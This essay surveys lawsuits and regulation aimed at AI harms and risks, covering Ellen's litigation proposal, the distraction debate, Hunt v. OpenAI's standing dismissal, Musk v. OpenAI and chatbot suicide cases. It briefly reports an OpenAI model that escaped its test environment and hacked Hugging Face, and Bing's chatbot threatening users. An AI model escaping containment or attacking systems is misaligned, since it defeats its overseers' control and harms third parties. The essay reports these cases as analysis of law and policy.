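# Present Harms and Future Risks as Targets of AI Lawsuits and Regulation

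## The argument for suing over harms that have already happened

Lawsuits and regulation can restrain artificial intelligence by targeting present harm or future risk. Present harm is damage that has already happened, or is happening now, to identifiable people or property. For example, an illustrator finds that a company copied her drawings to train an image generator, or a family lives downwind of the turbines that power a data centre. Future risk is damage that has not happened, and people dispute both how probable it is and what form it would take. The gravest future risk is catastrophe, meaning mass death or damage so large that no defendant could pay for it, with human extinction as the extreme case. People who want AI restrained disagree about which of these the law should target, and even some who worry about extinction want lawsuits to focus on present harm.

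Remmelt Ellen is one of them. In 2023 he posted a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where people pitch projects to donors. Ellen had co-founded AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers into research on AI safety, and he wanted $40,000 for six months' work connecting lawyers with artists, data workers, safety engineers and environmentalists who were already fighting AI companies. Harms, he wrote, are "concrete and legally targetable" in a way that future risks are not. They are also easier to cut at their source, and cutting them there would block off paths to extinction too. His case comes to four claims:

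1. Courts can act on concrete damage. A lawsuit makes both sides argue over evidence of what happened and who caused it, and a judge can then impose costs or restrictions on whoever did.
2. The remedy can reach the source of the harm. It can change how a company trains, designs, tests or powers its system, which goes further than paying victims or filtering outputs.
3. Blocking the harm also blocks routes to extinction.
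4. Rules about vaguely defined future risks leave companies room to keep scaling, that is, to keep training larger models with more data and more computing power.

A person can accept some of these four claims without accepting the others. A copyright lawyer can accept the claim about courts and have no opinion on extinction. Someone who fears extinction can agree that courts handle concrete damage well and still doubt that lawsuits over such damage help prevent extinction.

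The argument depends mostly on the idea that blocking present harms also blocks routes to extinction, and Ellen's reason for believing this is mainly about time. He said that researchers who had spent a decade or more on how to control very capable AI had made little or no progress, while companies had made a great deal of progress at scaling. He thought that a solution would take at least many decades at the current pace, and he suspected that none exists. Slower scaling helps in either case because it gives researchers time to catch up or to find out that they can't.

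If that is the reasoning, a lawsuit need not concern anything dangerous, as long as it makes scaling slower or more expensive. More kinds of lawsuit could therefore help than it first appears, but the argument is also easier to rebut. An illustrator who sues over copied drawings may accept royalties, which a rich company can pay before it trains the next, larger model. Delay also helps only if danger arrives gradually enough for courts to keep up.

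### Data, uses and compute

Ellen proposed restricting three things in a rough order, starting with data. He counted more than 25 organisations acting for people whose work or personal data AI companies had taken. He thought breaches of copyright, privacy and work contracts were fairly straightforward to prove, particularly in the European Union. Lawyers had already filed two class actions against OpenAI in the United States over the scraping of creative work. As far as he knew, nobody had brought a comparable case for creative workers in Europe.

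Ellen put uses next, by which he meant negligent engineering and harmful applications of finished models. He expected liability to be harder to establish here, partly because of the terms of service between AI companies and the developers who build on their models, and he wanted advice from product-safety experts in other industries. He put compute, the hardware and electricity behind the models, last. Its harms included carbon emissions and the toxic effects of mines, chip factories and server farms. He thought it would be years before any litigating organisation concentrated on them, although environmental groups had long fought coal plants in much the same way.

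Companies scale by adding data and compute, so a court order that limits either one directly affects scaling. An order that restricts how a model is used may leave the model just as large. To reduce the risk of catastrophe, it would have to work another way, such as by forcing a company to test more thoroughly before release.

Ellen preferred lawsuits to seeking new legislation because injunctions "do not require new laws or international cooperation". He also distrusted lobbying for regulation, which he thought tended to take the continued development of general-purpose AI as given, and safety research inside AI companies, which could use the results for marketing and recruitment. He thought funding other people's lawsuits would win over artists and AI ethics researchers who had grown hostile to those warning of extinction.

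A commenter who signed as J C found it baffling that taking companies to court could cause less conflict than working with them. Ellen answered that "suing companies is business as usual", since a case is about what a company did and why that is against the law, not about ideology. The conflict he wanted to reduce was the one between campaigners. That is a fair reply, but in making it Ellen concedes that relations with the laboratories would suffer, and J C thought safety researchers had gained what influence they had through those relations.

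Ellen also acknowledged that if lawyers prepare a decisive case badly and a judge dismisses it, the ruling can set a bad precedent and make it harder for the same class of plaintiffs to sue the company again. Much of his wider budget went toward avoiding that: $45,000 for research ahead of a European copyright case, another $45,000 for research ahead of a class action by data workers, and $48,000 for two legal experts to spend four weeks comparing routes through European law.

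### What a court can order and what a regulator can

Suppose a company sells a pressure cooker with a weak latch, and the lid flies off and scalds a woman, who sues. Liability is the duty, which courts enforce after the event, to pay for a harm one has caused or to stop it. Her case falls under product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for injuries from a defective design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning.

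If she wins, the court can award damages, which is money for the hospital bill, the lost wages and the pain. If the company knew about the latch and sold the cooker anyway, the court may add punitive damages to punish it and deter others. Damages don't oblige the company to change the latch, although it may choose to if they are large enough. An injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, can require a change. Here the judge might order the company to stop selling cookers with that latch.

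Regulation can act before anyone is hurt. A public authority can require every pressure cooker to have a lock that holds the lid down under pressure, and it can fine a manufacturer that breaks the rule even if its cookers have never hurt anybody. The rule also protects someone who has read about a dangerous latch and worries about her own cooker. To sue in a US federal court, she would first have to show standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury of her own. But someone must work out in advance what makes a latch dangerous, write a rule that describes it, and get that rule past manufacturers who would like a looser one. Ellen's complaint about rules for future risks is largely about this stage.

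The cooker also shows what "reaching the source" involves. A sticker warning users to stand back is a partial remedy, while a stronger latch is a remedy at the source. But perhaps the latch was weak because the company skipped pressure tests to get the cooker into shops sooner, and the same habit would one day let through an industrial boiler that explodes and destroys a building. In that case, skipping tests is a shared cause, meaning a practice that produces present harm and could also contribute to a catastrophe. An order to test every product before sale would address that practice, whereas an order to redesign one latch would not.

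Ellen's argument therefore has to pass three tests in any actual case: whether the law could act, whether the remedy reached the source of the harm, and whether it changed anything that bears on catastrophe. A lawsuit can do well on the first two and achieve nothing on the third, as with the redesigned latch. His low opinion of rules about future risk should be checked by applying the same tests to laws written with catastrophe in mind, because a rule full of loopholes may still do more than a lawsuit that nobody can bring.

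### The quarrel over distraction

Ellen was writing during a public dispute about the risks of AI. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, along with company executives. Critics replied that talk of extinction distracted from the people AI was already hurting.

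Bender and Hanna (2023) put the critics' case bluntly in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in *Scientific American* that August. Emily Bender is a linguist, and Alex Hanna studies the labour behind AI's training data. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through the software that manages workers. They wrote that these harms were the real threat and that AI's power to wipe out humanity was imagined.

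Other critics tried to explain how the distraction would work. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial of June 2023, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete to build one, which encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry. The editorial added that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities go unheard. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, from the same year, warned that regulators, the public and researchers could lose sight of more pressing problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation.

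Two signatories, the doctoral students Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, responded in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* in August 2023. They had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures for it. They argued that present harms and extinction share root causes, so setting one against the other makes both harder to prevent. One root cause, they wrote, is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. For example, a health system's algorithm meant to allocate care by need used past spending as a stand-in for need, and it discriminated against Black patients because less money had gone to them. Another root cause is competitive pressure with little accountability. Here they cited Microsoft's hurried release of its Bing chatbot, which went on to threaten and insult users. With far more capable future systems, they argued, the same two problems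 could lead to human marginalisation or extinction.

This argument differs from Ellen's, although it supports the same conclusion about blocking harm. Ellen's argument depends on lawsuits slowing companies down. Brauner and Chan's depends on a remedy fixing the failing that present and future harms share, so merely costing a company money is not enough. They wanted governments to monitor large uses of computing power, independent auditors to inspect AI laboratories, humans to oversee critical decisions, and more money to go into safety research, and did not look to the courts. They also acknowledged that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

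A third route from present harm to catastrophe requires no future superhuman system. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that the damage existing AI does to politics and society may magnify or complicate other existential risks. An existential risk factor need not kill everyone by itself, but it makes humanity more vulnerable to things that might. If the paper is right, a remedy for an ordinary harm could also slightly lower the risk of catastrophe. The paper describes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to future work, so it offers no way to calculate the size of that reduction.

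The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms rests on more premises than its advocates usually admit, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes them one by one. One version of the charge holds that such talk feeds hype and investment. Its advocates have to show that the talk caused the investment, though a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the worry. They also have to show that more investment would draw attention away from present harms, which does not follow automatically.

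### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

One part of the dispute can be tested by experiment. If warnings of extinction distract the public, people who have just read such warnings should care less about present harms than people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, that May, had 3,000 split evenly between the United States and the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

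Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. All participants then rated outcomes on some or all of three measures: whether AI is capable of causing them, how likely they are within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

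The existential headlines did what one would expect to beliefs about existential risk. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On present harms the results were mixed:

| Rating of immediate risks | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (adjusted P 0.00) | +0.12 (adjusted P 0.22) |
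| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (adjusted P 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted P 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (adjusted P 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted P 0.67) |

The capability figure in the middle column comes from the first experiment, and the other two figures come from the second. A P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, which is why the adjusted values matter.

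One result in the table fits the critics' claim about distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment, which was larger, showed a small difference in the opposite direction. It was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement in a category rather than one chosen at random. On balance, the data show no consistent sign of distraction, but they don't establish that the effect is zero.

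Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if existential harm means the end of humanity, so many of them may have been picturing something less severe.

The experiments settle less of the dispute than the paper's title suggests. Reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for years of news coverage. More importantly, the experiments measured the concern of ordinary people, which was not the critics' main worry. *Nature* wrote about investment and about who gets heard, and Noema listed regulators first. A legislature could spend its only AI debate of the year on extinction while every voter went on worrying about jobs, and these experiments would not detect it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies,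 likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Courts are less exposed to this problem than legislatures because judges have to rule on the cases plaintiffs file, whatever is in the news, while legislators choose which subjects to take up. This favours Ellen's route, though he did not make the point himself. However, money to bring cases is still scarce, and donors can be distracted.

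### Which warnings move people to act

Warnings of extinction may fail to move anyone, even if they do no damage to other causes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the strongest and weakest at motivating action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Pollsters like this method because it stops people from rating everything highly.

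Of the six themes, jobs did best, and children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and it ranked only fourth even among respondents aged 18 to 24, who rated it more favorably.

The team came from the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, the agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They acknowledge that they are not neutral and want the public to demand rules that would reduce AI's risks, including catastrophic ones. They had no evident reason to want catastrophe, their own chief worry, to finish last, but they did start with a theory about why extinction messages fail. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme, and one badly received line about AI as a therapist pulled down the mental-health average.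 A forced choice only ranks messages, so one that comes last may still persuade people.

Trippenbach and colleagues drew a political conclusion that resembles Ellen's legal one. Anger over a concrete harm, such as suicides linked to chatbots, could create demand for safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection. Once in place, these measures can also be used against catastrophic risks. They call this a spillover but do not claim it is certain. Campaigns might stop at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without putting any of these safeguards in place. Their plan also depends entirely on new regulation, which Ellen hoped to do without.

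Their test also predates an event that may have changed the ranking. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions to scripted messages on a dial. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script argued for catastrophic risk by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had got out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that the earlier groups had taken for conjecture now seemed plausible. Engagious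 also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and focus groups are small, so the size of the story's effect is unknown.

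## A lawsuit over a future catastrophe

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who has worked for years on public policy, asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii, where he lives, until its maker, OpenAI, could show that it had adequate safety measures. This was roughly the opposite of what Ellen recommends. Hunt represented himself and did not claim that ChatGPT had hurt him. He wanted the court to act before the harm came, because afterwards might be too late.

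In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an opinion essay in Scientific American, Hunt described working for two years with Hawaii's legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to adopt the precautionary principle, under which a government acts before harm appears. The bills died soon after they were introduced, and Congress had done nothing to fill the gap, so he sued.

Hunt called his demand a pause and listed the conditions for ending it. OpenAI would have to restore an earlier promise to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research, carry out its published safety plan, reform its governance, guard against election manipulation, and protect Hawaii's culture and natural resources. Some of these conditions are remedies at the source. For example, a court that dictated how much computing power OpenAI spends on safety would change how the company builds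 its models.

But Hunt had much less leverage than his demands required. Hawaii has about 1.4 million people. If he had won, OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off there and gone on training the same models for everyone else, which would have been far cheaper than meeting his conditions.

### What Hunt said Hawaii stood to lose

Hunt's complaint made five claims under state law. Three treated ChatGPT as a faulty product: defective design, negligent design and failure to warn. The fourth was public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public holds, such as safety. The fifth invoked Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which obliges the state to look after its natural resources.

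*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the order in which the US District Court for the District of Hawaii decided the first round of the case, lists the injuries Hunt alleged. He claimed that AI could disrupt or eliminate many of the state's professional jobs and harm tourism, small businesses and critical infrastructure. He also claimed that AI systems might misrepresent Hawaiian culture and language, spread misinformation, compromise elections and widen existing inequalities. He raised further security concerns because of Hawaii's military importance.

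This is a fairly ordinary list for a case that began with a fear of extinction. Hunt cited warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's own leaders, and OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries some risks. But he based his claims on local losses, perhaps because a court in Honolulu would find those easier to picture than extinction. On 17 September 2025 the judge still dismissed the complaint for lack of standing, without having to decide whether ChatGPT is dangerous.

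### How close an injury has to be

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff needs a personal stake in the outcome, and in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) it set out the test that federal judges still use. The plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete and personal injury. The defendant's conduct must be the cause, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy the injury.

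The plaintiffs in *Lujan* were conservationists who objected to a rule that exempted US-backed projects abroad from checks on their effects on endangered species. Two of them had visited the habitats of crocodiles in Egypt and of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. Both said they meant to go back, but neither had a date or a plan. The Court held that an intention to return some day did not make an injury imminent.

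*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) tightened the requirement that a threatened injury be imminent. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, because their own calls with clients and sources might be intercepted too. The Court held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' injury was too speculative because it assumed that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law to do so, that the surveillance court would approve, that the interception would work, and that the plaintiffs would be on the line at the time. Some of them had already spent money on travel to talk in person, but the Court held that plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that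 it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, so the standard is a little looser than "certainly impending" suggests.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether people could claim damages for a risk of harm that had not materialised. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court allowed damages claims by the 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to businesses, but not by the other 6,332, because their false alerts had stayed in its files. The Court added that someone facing a future harm may still seek an injunction to prevent it, if the risk is imminent and substantial. The decision therefore did not rule out Hunt's suit, because he sought an injunction, not damages.

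*Clapper* was the bigger obstacle. The judge quoted eight passages from Hunt's complaint, and each relied on a word such as "could", "may" or "potential". None described an injury that had happened or was about to happen. The judge also thought damage to an economy or a culture was too general to count as a concrete injury.

The judge also found that the injury was not personal to Hunt, who had not shown that AI threatened him any differently from his neighbours. Hunt had argued that he had specialised knowledge of AI safety and a record of campaigning on it, and that Hawaii's Supreme Court had accepted plaintiffs on those grounds. The judge said that plaintiffs in federal court must meet the stricter federal rules, and cited a 1988 appeal decision in which the court dismissed a man's claimed "computer expertise" as irrelevant. The judge also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a California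 judge reminded the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting" and dismissed their complaint about AI's risks to humanity.

This part of the test is especially hard to meet for anyone suing over extinction. Expert warnings are evidence that a risk exists, but the experts disagree enormously about its size and timing, and a judge can't call an event imminent when their estimates range from a few years away to never. Even if the evidence became good enough, a court might have only days to respond once an AI catastrophe was certainly impending, if it had any time at all. Hunt wanted the precautionary principle for this reason, but federal standing law is close to the opposite of that principle.

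### Who caused it, and whether the court could fix it

In its order, the court wrote little about causation separately, because OpenAI argued mainly about redress, the requirement that the court be able to remedy the injury. But causation would have been difficult to show too. If a hotel in Waikiki replaces its booking staff with software, the hotel made that decision, and it may have bought the software from a company other than OpenAI. A plaintiff suing over a future catastrophe would likewise have to show, before it happened, that it was likely to come from the defendant's models and not from a competitor's.

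On redress, OpenAI argued that Hunt had not claimed that OpenAI was the only company offering AI to the public, or that its rivals had better safeguards. Removing ChatGPT would leave those rivals' products in Hawaii. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market and that acting against a major contributor to a problem is enough even if others remain. The judge sided with OpenAI.

This reasoning makes it harder to stop any one company beforehand as more companies build the same dangerous kind of system, since each can point to the rest. But it is also a fair objection to Hunt's remedy, because restraining one company in a single state does little to prevent a catastrophe that any of several companies could cause.

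Hunt's best precedent was *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which states, cities and environmental groups challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court let the case proceed by five votes to four, although those cars produced only a small share of the world's emissions and no American rule could stop the planet from warming. Rising seas had already begun to cover land on the Massachusetts coast, much of which the state owned, and would cover more. The majority ruled that it was enough for regulation to slow this loss somewhat.

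The Hawaii judge distinguished that case because Congress had expressly allowed challenges to the agency's decisions, and a plaintiff with such a right need not meet the normal standards for redress and immediacy. Congress had given Hunt no similar right. He also lacked two advantages that Massachusetts had. He was not a state, and the Court had said that states deserve special consideration when they sue to protect their territory. And he could not point to anything he had already lost.

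### OpenAI's political question argument

OpenAI's second objection would have applied even if Hunt had lost his job to ChatGPT. It relied on the political question doctrine, under which federal courts refuse to decide matters that belong to Congress or the president. In its first version of the argument, OpenAI said Hunt's complaints were policy issues that the court could not resolve without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests", as the legal news service MLex reported in *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). OpenAI also said that public nuisance does not cover potential and abstract harm from a lawful product.

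That summer, the Senate had removed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI from President Trump's budget bill. Hunt's answer was that Congress had thereby preserved the states' authority over the technology, according to MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reported that OpenAI said this argument lacked merit and repeated that courts may not decide general policy grievances.

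Hunt only partly answered OpenAI's argument, because the Hawaii legislature's power to regulate AI does not show that a judge may do so when the legislature has declined to. But OpenAI's argument also goes too far if it covers every claim about the design of an AI system. Judges and juries in product cases regularly decide whether a design injured someone and weigh its dangers against its usefulness, without treating the latch on a pressure cooker, for example, as a political question. The argument is much stronger against the remedy Hunt wanted, because deciding how much of OpenAI's computing power should go to safety research looks a lot like legislation.

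The judge declined to rule on any of this because the lack of standing had already resolved the matter and an amended complaint might change the argument.

The judge thought Hunt could conceivably describe an injury that would qualify and let him refile every claim except public trust. In October he filed a new complaint and again asked for an injunction, and the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, as the newsletter Mealey's reported in *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI replied that the alleged harms were still in the future and that barring it from Hawaii would not cure them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). It is unclear from public reports whether the judge ruled on the new complaint. The September dismissal therefore did not end the case, and it did not change how OpenAI trains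 or tests its models.

### Starting from a loss that has begun

*Massachusetts v. EPA* suggests that a better way to bring a long-term danger into federal court is to sue over the harm it has already caused. Massachusetts did not have to prove how high the sea would be in 2100, because it had already lost some of its coast. The case is good support for Ellen's claim that concrete harms are the ones courts can act on, and it suggests that an existing injury can get a judge to consider a much larger future one.

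This approach works for climate change because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to both the present loss and the future one. With AI the connection is weaker. An illustrator whose drawings went into a training set has a real injury, but it isn't an early stage of human extinction. A better plaintiff would be someone harmed by an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, since the same failure in a more capable system could kill people. Hunt couldn't point to anyone like that in 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would make such a complaint sound less speculative, although the injured party was Hugging Face rather than a Hawaii resident who fears a future catastrophe.

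Even a past injury may not be enough for an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked a man unconscious during a traffic stop. He could sue for damages, but the Supreme Court held that he could not seek an order restricting chokeholds because he had not shown that officers were likely to choke him again. This is a problem for Ellen, because a plaintiff whose injury is over may have standing to seek damages but not an order to change the conduct that caused it. Plaintiffs whose harm is continuing or likely to recur don't have this problem.

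Some complaints about past conduct fail even earlier. Raw Story and AlterNet, two news outlets, accused OpenAI of stripping identifying information from thousands of their articles and using the articles to train its models. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024 because the outlets had shown no concrete injury. The following April she refused to let them revise their complaint, as Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. Ellen's division between concrete present harms and vague future ones is therefore a little too neat for federal courts, which can dismiss a claim about past conduct because the alleged injury is too abstract.

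### Courts with other rules

Article III binds only federal courts. States set their own rules on who may sue, and Hunt pointed out that Hawaii's are more generous. He still filed in federal court, relying on its power to hear disputes between citizens of different states. If he had filed in a Hawaii court, OpenAI could probably have moved the case to a federal one. But a federal judge who finds no standing in a case moved from state court normally has to send it back, so OpenAI's best argument, that Hunt lacked standing, would have returned the case to the Hawaii court. Hunt would still have had to prove his claims there, and nuisance or product liability is difficult to prove without an injury under any state's law.

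State courts can also act quickly when a specific person is in danger. In April 2026 an anonymous Californian sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he would return to it to plan threats now that he was out of a mental health facility. Her request for an emergency order, *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), is dated Friday, 10 April. The following Monday, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

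That harm also lay at least partly in the future, but she could name the man, describe what he had done and ask for something that would plainly help. The remedy was also narrow: it kept one user off one service for about three weeks and did not change the model. The danger was less definite when Seth Brunell asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its language model. In *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), the Vermont Superior Court applied a test of "immediate and irreparable injury" and refused the order a day after he filed his motions.

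Climate campaigners have gone furthest in using courts to prevent future damage, and Hunt borrowed from them. According to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025), his opposition to OpenAI's motion relied on a 2024 settlement in which Hawaii promised a group of young plaintiffs that it would cut transport emissions to zero by 2045. Those plaintiffs had sued the state's transport department under the public trust doctrine, which sets out the duties of the state. The judge permanently rejected Hunt's public trust claim because OpenAI is a private company.

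Hawaii has also sued BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell and others in state court for selling products that they allegedly knew would warm the planet. The Trump administration tried to stop the lawsuit by suing Hawaii in federal court the day before the state filed. In April 2026 Judge Helen Gillmor, who sits in the same federal district that dismissed Hunt's complaint, ruled that the federal government had no standing. The rule that kept Hunt out of federal court thus protected Hawaii's lawsuit. Gillmor wrote that speculation about how an unfiled lawsuit might harm the government was "not a concrete injury-in-fact", as quoted in Reuters' *US Judge Rejects Trump Admin Bid to Block Hawaii Climate Lawsuit* (2026). Her order, *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026), dismissed the case with prejudice, so the government cannot bring it again.

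The best-known judgment of this kind came in a Dutch case, in which Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands over the slow pace of its climate policy. Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of a general interest, so Urgenda did not have to find a citizen who had already been harmed. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. The Supreme Court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which require a state to act against a "real and immediate risk". It interpreted "immediate" to include risks that directly threaten people even if the damage is decades away, an interpretation that an American judge applying *Clapper* would be unlikely to accept.

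*Urgenda* is still an imperfect model for a suit against an AI company. The judges could take their 25 percent from international climate science that the Dutch government accepted, but there is no agreed figure for how much safety testing is needed to prevent a catastrophe. The defendant was also a state with human rights obligations. When campaigners tried the approach on Shell, a court ordered the company to cut its emissions by 45 percent, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024. The appeal judges agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but found no basis for imposing that percentage. An AI company ordered to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety would surely make the same objection.

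A state can also sue on the public's behalf, as California has since done against OpenAI. Legislatures don't have to meet a standing test, and those in California and New York have passed statutes on catastrophic AI risk. But a bill has to win a vote, and Hunt's effort in Hawaii had already failed at that stage.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI got much further in federal court than Hunt's, but it had far less to do with safety. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and had given it tens of millions of dollars, and he accused it of betraying its charitable purpose by turning itself into a business. Courts know how to handle a complaint like this, about a specific promise and a particular person's money.

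In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's change to a for-profit company before trial. Musk, his AI company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had asked her to bar a range of business activities under antitrust and state law, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that the judge thought it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. She also saw evidence that Musk had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

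The trial ran from April to May 2026. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, but Gonzalez Rogers kept the trial from turning into a debate about AI's dangers. The jury had to consider what OpenAI had promised and when Musk knew that it had broken the promise. A view on extinction would not have helped with either question. On 18 May the jury ruled against him in the $150 billion suit, according to Reuters' report on another of his cases, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His claims failed because he had filed them too late.

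Deadlines like this one complicate the advice to wait for a concrete harm. The time allowed for a lawsuit generally starts when the plaintiff learns of the wrong, or should have learned of it. Someone who watches a company break its promises for several years while waiting for clearer evidence can lose the right to sue before it appears.

A win for Musk might have affected the risk of catastrophe by making it harder for OpenAI to raise money and so to train larger models. By Ellen's reasoning about buying time, that would have had some value. But xAI also trains large models and competes for the same investors, so some of the money might have moved from OpenAI to xAI.

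## Lawsuits over suicides and delusions linked to chatbots

Hunt initially lost in Hawaii because he could not describe an injury of his own, whereas Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son. Sewell Setzer III killed himself in February 2024, aged 14, after ten months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters and imitations of celebrities. That October, Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida.

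When the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, she had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true. The story she told in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is therefore Garcia's account, which no jury has tested. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to one that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He withdrew to his bedroom and quit the basketball team. A human therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. Sewell's last messages were to one of the characters.

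Garcia also alleged that the app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, set up Character Technologies to get around Google's safety rules. They had built a chatbot called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left, founded the company and released their own chatbot about a year later. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which rehired them both. If Garcia's allegation was right, her son's death had a cause of the kind Brauner and Chan worry about, since Google's caution only moved the release to another company.

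In May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. She also allowed the claims against Google, which alleged that it had supplied a component of the app and had knowingly helped to put a defective product on the market. Plaintiffs who want the harm fixed at its source need claims like these against suppliers, because the company that runs an app may have little control over the model inside it.

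### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability appeals to plaintiffs because they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. But it applies to products, not services, and courts have been reluctant to treat words or ideas as products. For instance, when families blamed a school shooting on video games and films, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in them were not products.

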